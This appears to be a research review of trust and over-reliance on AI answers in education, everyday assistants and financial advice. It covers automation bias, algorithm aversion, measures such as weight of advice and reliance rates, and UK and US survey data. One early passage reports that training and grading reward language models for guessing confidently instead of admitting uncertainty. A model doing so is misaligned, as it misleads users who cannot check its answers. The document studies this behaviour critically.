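# Trust and over-reliance on AI answers in education, everyday assistants and financial advice

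## Trust, reliance and reliability: the ideas the evidence rests on

Trust in AI answers is the expectation that an answer from a chatbot or automated assistant will be right, or at least helpful, when the person asking cannot be sure. Over-reliance is accepting such an answer when it is wrong. Researchers studied trust and over-reliance in cockpits and control rooms for decades before chatbots existed. Both now matter in everyday life too, because people ask AI questions they once took to a teacher, a search engine or a bank. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which most messages to ChatGPT asked for information or practical guidance.

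### The systems

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini accept questions on any subject in ordinary language and write answers. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. "Virtual assistant" is a looser term that covers voice assistants on phones and speakers, the summaries that search engines show above their links, and customer-service bots on company websites. Many of these now run on language models too, though someone reading a search summary may not have chosen to consult an AI. An AI tutor is usually a language model with added course material and teaching instructions, such as to give hints before solutions.

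Automated financial advice comes in two kinds that work very differently. A robo-adviser such as Betterment typically asks the customer a fixed set of questions about age, income, goals and tolerance for loss, then applies rules to the answers to pick a portfolio. The same answers produce the same portfolio, and an auditor can inspect the rules in advance. When someone asks a language model whether to pay off a loan or save for retirement, the model generates a new answer each time, and its advice can change with the wording of the question. Robo-advisers can give bad advice, since the questionnaire may miss a large debt, but their mistakes lie in rules that somebody wrote down.

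### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

The first stage of training rewards a language model for predicting likely text. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the model separates more likely continuations from less likely ones, not true from false. The likely continuation is often true, since people write "Paris" after "the capital of France is" far more often than anything else. But it can be false when the training text contains little about the subject, such as the birthday of an obscure person or the exit fee on a particular savings account. A wrong date or fee fits the pattern of the sentence as well as the right one does, and the sentence reads just as smoothly.

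Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess instead of declining to answer because of how developers train and grade them, and compare this to a student guessing in an exam. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right is then worth 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero, so a model tuned to score well will always guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right exceeded one half. Kalai and colleagues argue that most evaluations penalise models for admitting uncertainty. Developers also adjust models using people's ratings of their answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a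 hedged one, so this adjustment can reward models for sounding sure.

A model may contain some information about its own errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that the probability they assign to an answer roughly matches how often it is right. But this information may not reach the reader. The paper also cites a proof that no language model can be free of false statements across all possible inputs, though the proof does not show how often models err on the questions people actually ask.

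Readers have lost an old and fairly useful cue to whether a writer knows the subject. Writing a clear, well-organised paragraph on pension tax used to require knowing something about it. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes polished prose as an imperfect signal of competence that depended on the effort needed to produce it, and language models have removed most of that effort. Readers also tend to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, a habit psychologists had documented by the 1990s. The habit served people tolerably well while good prose and knowledge went together.

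### Three things that come apart

Suppose a man wants to return a pair of boots and asks the shop's customer-service bot how long he has. He has little trust in such bots, but the phone line has closed for the night. The bot answers sixty days, so he plans to return the boots next month. His trust is low, but he relies on the answer completely. The bot answers 95 of every 100 questions about returns correctly, so its reliability is high, much higher than he supposes. This answer is one of the other five, because the limit is thirty days. By acting on it, he has over-relied on a reliable system that he distrusts. A survey of trust would class him as a sceptic, even though a log of his actions would show that he relied on the bot.

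The distinction between the attitude and the behaviour comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust between people and people's trust in machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does. They link the two with a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or may be confident enough in their own skill to leave it off.

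Lee and See then compare trust with what the system can do. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds them is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. They add a second requirement, specificity, which is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. Chatbots make this requirement harder to meet than autopilots did, because the same chat window takes questions about school chemistry and local inheritance tax, and the answers look alike whether the model is strong or weak on the subject.

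Later research has distinguished more sharply between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, meaning that they can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. They also note that people may have to rely on a system they do not highly trust.

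### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The older literature began with accidents. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) called the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse, which correspond to over-reliance and under-reliance.

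Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and colleagues at NASA studied a specific form of misuse that they named automation bias. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, even when that information contradicts it.

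*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

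The students relied on the aid too much even though, in the same session, they underestimated its reliability. It notified them correctly of 94% of events, but they put the figure at about 81%. This makes it harder to explain their over-reliance as simple credulity. Despite over-relying on its bad advice, students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it.

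A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, telling people they must verify the aid's instructions and printing the word "Verify" beside each one made no measurable difference to either error. Teaching people about automation bias lowered the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but left omissions unchanged. Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that those who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to err. However, accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect, so the difference may reflect the traits of careful pilots more than the effect of accountability.

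The students were dividing their attention among several displays. Someone reading a chatbot's answer at home is under less pressure, which might make checking easier. But the students had an accurate gauge on the same screen, and a chatbot user usually doesn't.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

From the 2010s, psychologists also asked whether people prefer the judgement of a formula or of a human. Two well-known papers seem to give opposite answers.

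*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies. In the first, 361 participants played the part of an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model built on the same data forecast better. Before the forecasts that counted towards a bonus, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Each then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. They also had less confidence in it, around 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen neither the model's forecasts nor their own tested. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence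 in themselves.

The choice cost them money, because their own forecasts earned an average bonus of $1.38 and the model's would have earned $1.78. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both perform saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. The pattern held when the alternative was another person's forecasts, so vanity cannot fully explain it. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

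Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used a judge-advisor design, in which a person answers, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164), but half were told that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other participants. Those told it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way from their original guess towards the advice, compared with 30% for the others. People also gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm when they predicted the chart position of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the attraction result, and the researchers expected the reverse.

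The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst found aversion in people who had seen the algorithm err, whereas Logg found appreciation in people who had not yet seen it perform. Dietvorst's own control groups, who had not seen the model's record either, preferred the model or were indifferent. People's choices also depend on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues reran one of Dietvorst's forecasting tasks with no performance information, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

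People can appreciate an algorithm's advice without over-relying on it. In a further experiment, the algorithm's advice pooled the estimates of 314 people, and the most accurate policy was to adopt it outright. Participants moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the advice, so they under-relied on the algorithm even though they favoured it over a human adviser.

Later work suggests that trust in AI also depends largely on the kind of task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies, led by Jackson Lu, which found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. By that account, people should trust AI more readily for a stock forecast than for their own retirement plan. A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), pooled 440 results from about 76,000 participants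 and found a small average aversion to AI, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with context and was changing quickly.

Most of this evidence comes from advice given as a number, a recommendation or a label. Jones and colleagues point out that an open conversation carries much more. It may expose an adviser's weaknesses, but it also lets the adviser use rhetoric and flattery.

### When the asker cannot check

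Dietvorst's participants lost confidence because the experimenters showed them the right answer after every forecast. People who ask an AI about school, everyday matters or money rarely get that feedback. A pupil who asks why the seasons change lacks the knowledge she would need to catch a wrong explanation. If the error surfaces at all, it may be as a lost mark weeks later, with nothing to connect it to the chatbot. Someone who asks a voice assistant whether leftover rice is safe to eat will probably be fine whatever the answer, and so learns almost nothing about how reliable the assistant is.

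Financial advice is especially hard to judge because, as Logg and colleagues observe, the accuracy of a forecast may not be known for years or even decades. Because luck can make a sound investment lose money or a reckless one double in value, an investor cannot judge the advice from a single outcome. Jones and colleagues warn that without timely feedback, people's reliance on an assistant can stop matching its reliability. Seeing an algorithm make a mistake can put people off it even when it deserves their confidence, but they have no reason to rely on it less if they don't notice its mistakes.

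## How over-reliance is defined and measured

Chatbot users rarely learn whether an answer was right, so researchers choose questions with known answers and record what people do with the advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that over-reliance is usually defined as either adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system when delegating is undesirable. Most experiments measure only whether people adopt wrong outputs, and most of those follow the same procedure.

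### The judge-advisor design

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person (the judge) answers a question, sees advice from a source (the advisor), and then gives a final answer. The final answer may repeat the first one, copy the advice or differ from both. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits the design to the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley. Early versions used human advisors and asked for numbers, such as the year the Suez Canal opened.

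Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran the procedure with 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants made a classification and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's verdict and could keep or change their answer. They earned 12 cents for each correct decision and got no feedback during the task.

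The design is useful because it records each person's answer before they see the AI's. If their final answer is wrong and matches the AI's, a researcher needs the first answer to tell whether they changed a right answer after seeing the AI's or would have been wrong anyway.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

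Suppose a woman guesses that a boiler repair will cost £200, an assistant tells her £300, and she settles on £240. She has moved £40 of the £100 towards the advice, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and 0.5 means she settled halfway between the two figures. If the advice equals her first guess, the formula divides by zero and the trial yields no weight.

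People tend to move less than halfway from their first estimate toward the advice they receive, a habit psychologists call egocentric discounting. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two possible causes of this discounting: people anchor on their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. Chatbots give reasons, so results from experiments where the advice is only a number may not apply to them.

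The weight of advice measures reliance, but it cannot show over-reliance by itself. The woman's weight of 0.4 is too high if the repair really costs £200 and too low if it costs £300.

### Two rates for right and wrong answers

For questions with a right answer, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates, which many later studies have adopted. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's wrong first answers that they correct when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of their right first answers that they keep when the AI is wrong. Over-reliance, on this definition, is the share of those right answers that they give up for the AI's wrong advice. Both rates exclude questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because it is then impossible to tell whose judgement the person followed.

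Take a person who answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help and changes an answer only when the AI disagrees.

| Who is right at first | Questions | What the person does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | Adopts the AI's answer on 24 | 24 |
| Only the person | 10 | Keeps their own answer on 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
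| Total | 100 | | 78 |

Relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.4. The person's final score is 78. They would have scored 60 alone, 80 by always following the AI, and 90 if they could always tell which of the two was right. They missed that maximum by 12 points because they rejected six good corrections and abandoned six right answers. The error rate is much higher for abandoned answers only because there were 10 chances to make that mistake, compared with 30 chances to reject a good correction.

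A person can raise relative AI reliance to 1 by accepting everything, so researchers need to consider both rates together. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines them by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means they follow both equally often, so they are not telling right advice from wrong. Here the ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, so the person can tell them apart, but not very well.

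A single overall score can hide over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people were no better at overriding wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

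Published over-reliance figures also depend heavily on what researchers divide by. The person in the example abandoned six right answers, and four defensible calculations give very different results.

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Right answers abandoned, out of right answers that met wrong advice | 6 of 10 | 60% |
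| Right answers abandoned, out of all disagreements | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| Right answers abandoned, out of all right first answers | 6 of 60 | 10% |

A low over-reliance figure can depend on which questions are counted. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced trivia players answered quiz questions, looked at suggestions from two AI teammates and then settled on a final answer. The paper reports over-reliance of only 1.7%, but this is a share of all the questions the humans first got right, including those the AIs also got right. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%.

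### When following wrong advice is sensible

If the person in the example had followed the AI every time, they would have accepted all 20 of its wrong answers. Their relative self-reliance would have been zero, the worst possible, but their score would have gone up by two points.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this exposes a flaw in the usual definition, which they call outcome-graded because it judges each decision by its result. Suppose an AI predicts that two borrowers with identical loan applications will repay, and one of them defaults. On the outcome-graded definition, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately in one case and over-relied in the other, although nothing distinguished the two when the officer decided. Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded definition, on which people should follow the AI if they can expect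 it to do better than they would, and their own judgment if not. An unsure person who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and that remains a good decision even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

They also show that perfect outcome-graded reliance does not guarantee a good result. Suppose an AI is right only 10% of the time, and two people can always tell when it is right. Alone, one is 80% accurate and the other 50%. Both rely on the AI perfectly, yet their final accuracy is 82% and 55%.

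Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn the strategy-graded idea into a calculation in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the question, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. This decision-maker's score is the benchmark. The baseline is the better of two fixed rules, always following the AI or always following the person. A real person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they follow the AI. They over-rely if that share is higher than the rational decision-maker's, and under-rely if it is lower.

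In the worked example there were 40 disagreements, and the person followed the AI in 30 of them. If the questions contain enough clues for a rational decision-maker to spot every AI error, that decision-maker would also follow the AI 30 times but would score 90. The person therefore relied on the AI the right number of times but sometimes on the wrong questions, and Guo and colleagues would attribute the whole 12-point shortfall to poor discrimination. If nothing in the questions reveals which AI answers are wrong, the rational decision-maker would follow the AI in all 40 disagreements and score 80, so the person under-relied by following it in only 30. By this definition the person did not over-rely in either case, even though they gave up six of the ten right answers that the AI contradicted.

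Distinguishing how often people follow an AI from which questions they follow it on changed how Guo and colleagues interpreted earlier experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. They followed the AI more often than the benchmark rate, but this hurt their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions, and the effect was very small. Telling them to trust the AI less would hardly have helped, because they needed a way to spot its errors.

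Another reanalysis covers an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice, as the judge-advisor design requires, came closer to the right level of reliance than those who saw the advice straight away, though they were slightly worse at telling when to follow it. Chatbot users rarely commit to an answer before they ask, so experiments that make them do so may make their reliance on AI look closer to the right level than it is in ordinary use.

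Experiments can also make sensible deference look unwise by including more wrong advice than the AI usually gives. The AI in the hotel review experiment was 86% accurate on reviews of that kind, but Schemmer and colleagues selected 16 reviews so that half its verdicts were wrong, and did not tell participants how accurate it was. Someone who deferred every time would have scored 50%. This selection gives researchers enough wrong advice to study, but the scores do not show how well deference would work with the usual mix of right and wrong answers.

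### The limits of deference

One good reply to the case for deference is that some mistakes do more harm than others. In the worked example, the AI was right in three-quarters of the disagreements, which is reason enough to follow it if every question is worth one point. But suppose the question is whether to move some savings, and following the AI gains £100 if it is right and loses £500 if it is wrong. Following it would then lose £50 on average, and would be worthwhile only if the AI's chance of being right were above five in six. The framework of Guo and colleagues allows for this because it scores decisions by their payoffs. In most experiments, every question pays the same, so the results cannot show whether people become more careful when more is at stake.

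Errors also cluster in particular kinds of question. Suppose an assistant is right on 76 of 80 general questions but only 4 of 20 questions about local tax rules. A person who is right 60% of the time on both kinds would score 80 out of 100 by always following the assistant, but 88 by following it on the general questions and ignoring it on local tax. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which nobody can detect, from systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there.

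Chatbot users seldom know how often an assistant is wrong on their kind of question. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to predict how a language model will do in one area from its successes and failures in another. Fok and Weld accept that their preferred strategy can backfire if people misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's.

The framework of Guo and colleagues also gives the decision-maker only two choices, their own answer or the AI's. People using AI at home can usually check the answer as well. If a savings account's exit fee is on the bank's website, accepting a chatbot's figure without checking it is hard to defend, even if the chatbot is usually right. Deferring to the AI is therefore easiest to justify when checking is difficult and a mistake would do little harm.

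It also assumes that the person has some reason to think the AI is the better judge. Judge-advisor data cannot show whether they do, because someone who defers after considering the AI's record produces the same data as someone who accepts its answer with minimal scrutiny. The researchers Shaw and Nave call the second behavior cognitive surrender.

### The April 2026 review of measures

Researchers have not settled on one definition of over-reliance. In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. Ten used the two rates of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two took a "dominance" view and looked at whether the AI's influence helped or harmed people's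 decisions.

The same event can have opposite names under these views. When a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's right one, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, but under the dominance view it is "beneficial over-reliance". When the person and the AI make the same mistake independently, it counts as over-reliance under the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case.

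The 22 studies also varied in what they measured. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure shows whether the advice was right. The review itself defines over-reliance inconsistently. In its main text, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, but the formula in its appendix counts only cases where people abandoned a right answer and divides them by all disagreements. The appendix also swaps the numerator and denominator in the formula for weight of advice.

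The review probably understates the confusion, since Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. The studies they included also don't closely resemble everyday chatbot use. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, mostly paid online workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most tasks had a fixed answer that people could accept or reject. Generative AI often gives open-ended answers, and Raees and Papangelis describe measures for it as highly underexplored.

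### Learning and open-ended advice

Both of Schemmer and colleagues' rates require a first answer, which a student who asks an AI how to begin a problem may not have. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a measure that does not require one. The researchers studied 315 conversations in which university students used ChatGPT during science, mathematics, economics and public health quizzes. For each conversation, they recorded whether ChatGPT's response was factually correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. This captures cases that a right-or-wrong measure would miss, such as a correct explanation of something the student did not ask about, or good advice that the student followed but applied wrongly.

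If a study doesn't collect a student's first answer, researchers can't tell whether the AI changed the student's mind. A correct final answer also doesn't show that the student learned anything. Most measures would count copying a correct solution as a success, because the student relied on correct advice, but that student may be unable to solve the next problem alone. Measuring learning requires a later test without the AI, which some classroom trials include.

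Over-reliance on advice about careers, relationships or money is difficult to define and measure for other reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. Even when facts can be checked, a chatbot's reply may contain ten claims, eight of them right, and the person may act on three of the ten. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to classify someone who accepts a model's argument but not its recommendation. They also note that a model can influence people over many turns of a conversation, for instance by suggesting early on how to frame the problem, so there may be no single moment when the person takes or rejects the advice.

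As replacements, they suggest comparing a person's draft with the final text to see how much came from the model, following changes across a conversation, and recording whether people open the sources. They also propose defining over-reliance as relying on the model and failing to achieve the desired result. This would work for questions without a reference answer, but it is open to Fok and Weld's objection about luck. An investor who follows sound advice and loses money in a market crash would count as having over-relied. Recording whether people checked the advice avoids that problem because it captures what they did before they knew the result, though someone can check carefully and still be wrong.

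### Why trust questionnaires cannot stand in for behaviour

Asking people how much they trust an AI is much easier than measuring over-reliance, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review collected self-reports, such as trust or confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire were more likely to follow an AI's recommendations (correlation 0.425). But the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much people agreed with the advice, so they don't reliably predict what any one person will do. People with lower scores also tended to use the underlying evidence more. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

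Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. In the hotel review experiment, half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw highlights showing which words had influenced it. Average trust, as measured by questionnaire, was almost identical, at 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them. Yet people who saw the highlights corrected 39% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, compared with 30% for those who did not. That difference was only just statistically significant.

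Even a trust score that predicted behaviour perfectly would not measure over-reliance, because it contains no information about whether the advice was right.

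## What people say in surveys about trusting AI answers

Surveys can show how many people expect AI answers to be right, on which subjects, and how trust in AI compares with trust in other sources, but not whether people follow wrong advice. Their results vary widely. In one large survey, 6% of UK adults say they trust chatbot answers, and in another about 70% do. In American polls about money, the figures range from 18% to 82%. Much of the difference comes from who answered and exactly what the pollsters asked.

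### Trust by subject

The highest UK figures come from an Oxford Internet Institute survey of 2,002 adults, conducted online in December 2025 and reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026). Each person rated six sources of information on two subjects picked at random from six, using a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". People who had never used a chatbot also answered.

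| Subject | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

People trusted chatbots less than they trusted experts and online search on every subject, and less than friends and family on all but climate change. Chatbots ranked above newspapers and television, and well above social media.

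Most of this trust is moderate. On elections, for example, only a quarter of the people who trusted chatbots said they trusted them "very much". Someone who answers "somewhat" might treat a chatbot as a decent starting point and check anything important, or might usually accept what it says.

How often people used chatbots was by far the strongest predictor of trust. Those who used them at least weekly had between 3.3 and 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the subject, after allowing for age, gender, education and political views. Odds ratios sound larger than the differences they describe. For example, if 50% of less frequent users trusted chatbots, four times the odds would mean that 80% of weekly users did.

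The survey cannot show whether people use chatbots more because they trust them or come to trust them through use. Trust that grows with use may not be based on evidence, since users seldom find out when an answer is wrong.

### An online panel and the wider population

Enock and Margetts recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid studies. They matched the sample to the UK population by age, gender and region, but people who join the site are likely to be more at ease with technology than the general public. In this sample, 92.7% had used a chatbot, 59% had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good.

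Other surveys find much less use. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* (2025), a survey of 2,000 UK adults for the BBC, found that 58% had ever used a generative AI tool. Ipsos did its fieldwork in April and May 2025, so some of the gap may reflect seven months of growth. A better comparison is a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), whose fieldwork began in November 2025. Researchers wrote to randomly chosen addresses, offered a paper questionnaire to people who did not want to answer online, and received 30,698 responses. They found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months.

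The government survey is a probability sample, so people are invited at random and cannot volunteer. This makes it much less likely than a panel of website members to over-represent people who enjoy using computers. It is not a perfect cross-section either, because only about one in five adults at the chosen addresses replied.

The two surveys are most directly comparable on weekly use. About 68% of the Oxford sample used chatbots at least weekly. In the government survey, three-quarters of generative AI users did so, or about 44% of all adults. The Oxford results imply that about 80% of weekly users trusted chatbots at least somewhat on legal matters, compared with 46% of everyone else. If the Oxford sample had the same share of weekly users as the government survey, a rough calculation puts overall trust on legal matters at about 61%, instead of the reported 69%.

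So the panel's heavy use of chatbots probably inflates the Oxford figures by several points, but most people would still say they trust chatbots somewhat. The calculation corrects only for frequency of use, and Prolific members who rarely use chatbots may still be more trusting than other people who rarely use them.

The Oxford survey's respondents were all adults, and none of its six topics was a school subject. The government survey covers education, but it mainly measures how many people use AI for it. Among generative AI users who answered online, 27% had used it for education or study, rising to 73% of those aged 16 to 19. These figures don't measure how much students trusted the answers. A student might accept a chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis, check it against a textbook, or only want help tidying an essay.

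### News and summaries

The 6% figure is for trust in AI answers about news and comes from the 2026 Digital News Report, for which the polling company YouGov surveyed 97,520 people in 48 markets early in the year. Across those markets, 20% of people trust chatbots' responses for news and 37% trust news in general, according to the Reuters Institute's *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026). *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in the UK, 6% trust AI answers and 30% trust news.

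This reverses the Oxford ranking, which put chatbots above newspapers and television. Both surveys used online panels, so the type of sample cannot fully explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that most people in the UK have never got news from a chatbot. Only 4% had done so in the previous week, so the rest were mostly judging something they do not do. News is also harder to get right than an explanation of how public services work, because it changes by the hour. And "at least somewhat" is a low threshold for trust, so on a four-point scale with no middle option it will include many people who have no strong view.

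Experience also makes a large difference to trust in news from chatbots. NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts this trust at 44% among people who already use them. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the report, says that more people use chatbots for news in countries where trust in them for news is higher, and that this link is stronger than for social media or search.

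In a May 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults, just over a third said they trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information (BBC and Ipsos, *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, 2025). Among people under 35, half did. Some participants in the accompanying discussion groups said they trusted AI because a machine should be less prone to error or bias than a person.

In the BBC and Ipsos survey, the share of people who disagreed with the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" rose by 11 percentage points after they learned that AI summaries may contain mistakes. This suggests that trust scores depend partly on what the questionnaire has just brought to mind. General caution also does not always lead to an intention to check, as 64% agreed that it is important to watch for errors in AI content, but only 38% said they would question the information in an AI summary.

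Survey figures on checking sources depend on whose answers the pollster counts. Tobitt reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources. Arguedas puts the figure at about 4%, compared with 19% for search engines. Both can be right, because the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, most of whom never use chatbots for news.

### Trust in AI advice about money

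The same problem affects the most widely reported survey of AI and personal finance. Gallup and Edward Jones, a financial services firm, surveyed 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over in March and April 2026, using a panel that Gallup recruits by probability sampling. Many reports gave the share of Americans who had used AI for financial guidance as about one in five. Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* put it at about 18% of American adults. The headline of Morga (2026), *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, has the same error, although the article itself gives the correct base for the percentage.

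The 18% who used AI are a share of adults who had sought financial guidance from any source in the past year, according to Gallup's own account (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*). About three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so AI users made up only 13 or 14% of all adults. Among those who sought guidance, 73% did their own internet research, 35% asked family and 32% went to a professional adviser.

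Gallup asked all respondents, including those who had sought no guidance, how much confidence they had in each source's expertise in managing money. About three in ten had at least some confidence in AI, compared with 79% for financial advisers. Only 3% had a great deal of confidence in AI. The share with at least some confidence in AI was 36% among millennials, 32% among Generation Z, 27% among Generation X and 15% among baby boomers, so it was fewer than half even in the age groups that used AI most.

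A second survey using a probability sample found similar wariness about a different use of AI. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) asked 4,073 US adults about the AI that banks, lenders and insurers use. Of these, 42% felt negative about its growing use and 18% felt positive. Only 20% were comfortable with AI approving or denying mortgages, while 62% accepted it for flagging fraud and 80% for finding the fastest way home in traffic. People may object to an AI deciding whether they get a loan and still be happy to ask a chatbot how loans work, so these figures are not evidence that people distrust chatbot answers.

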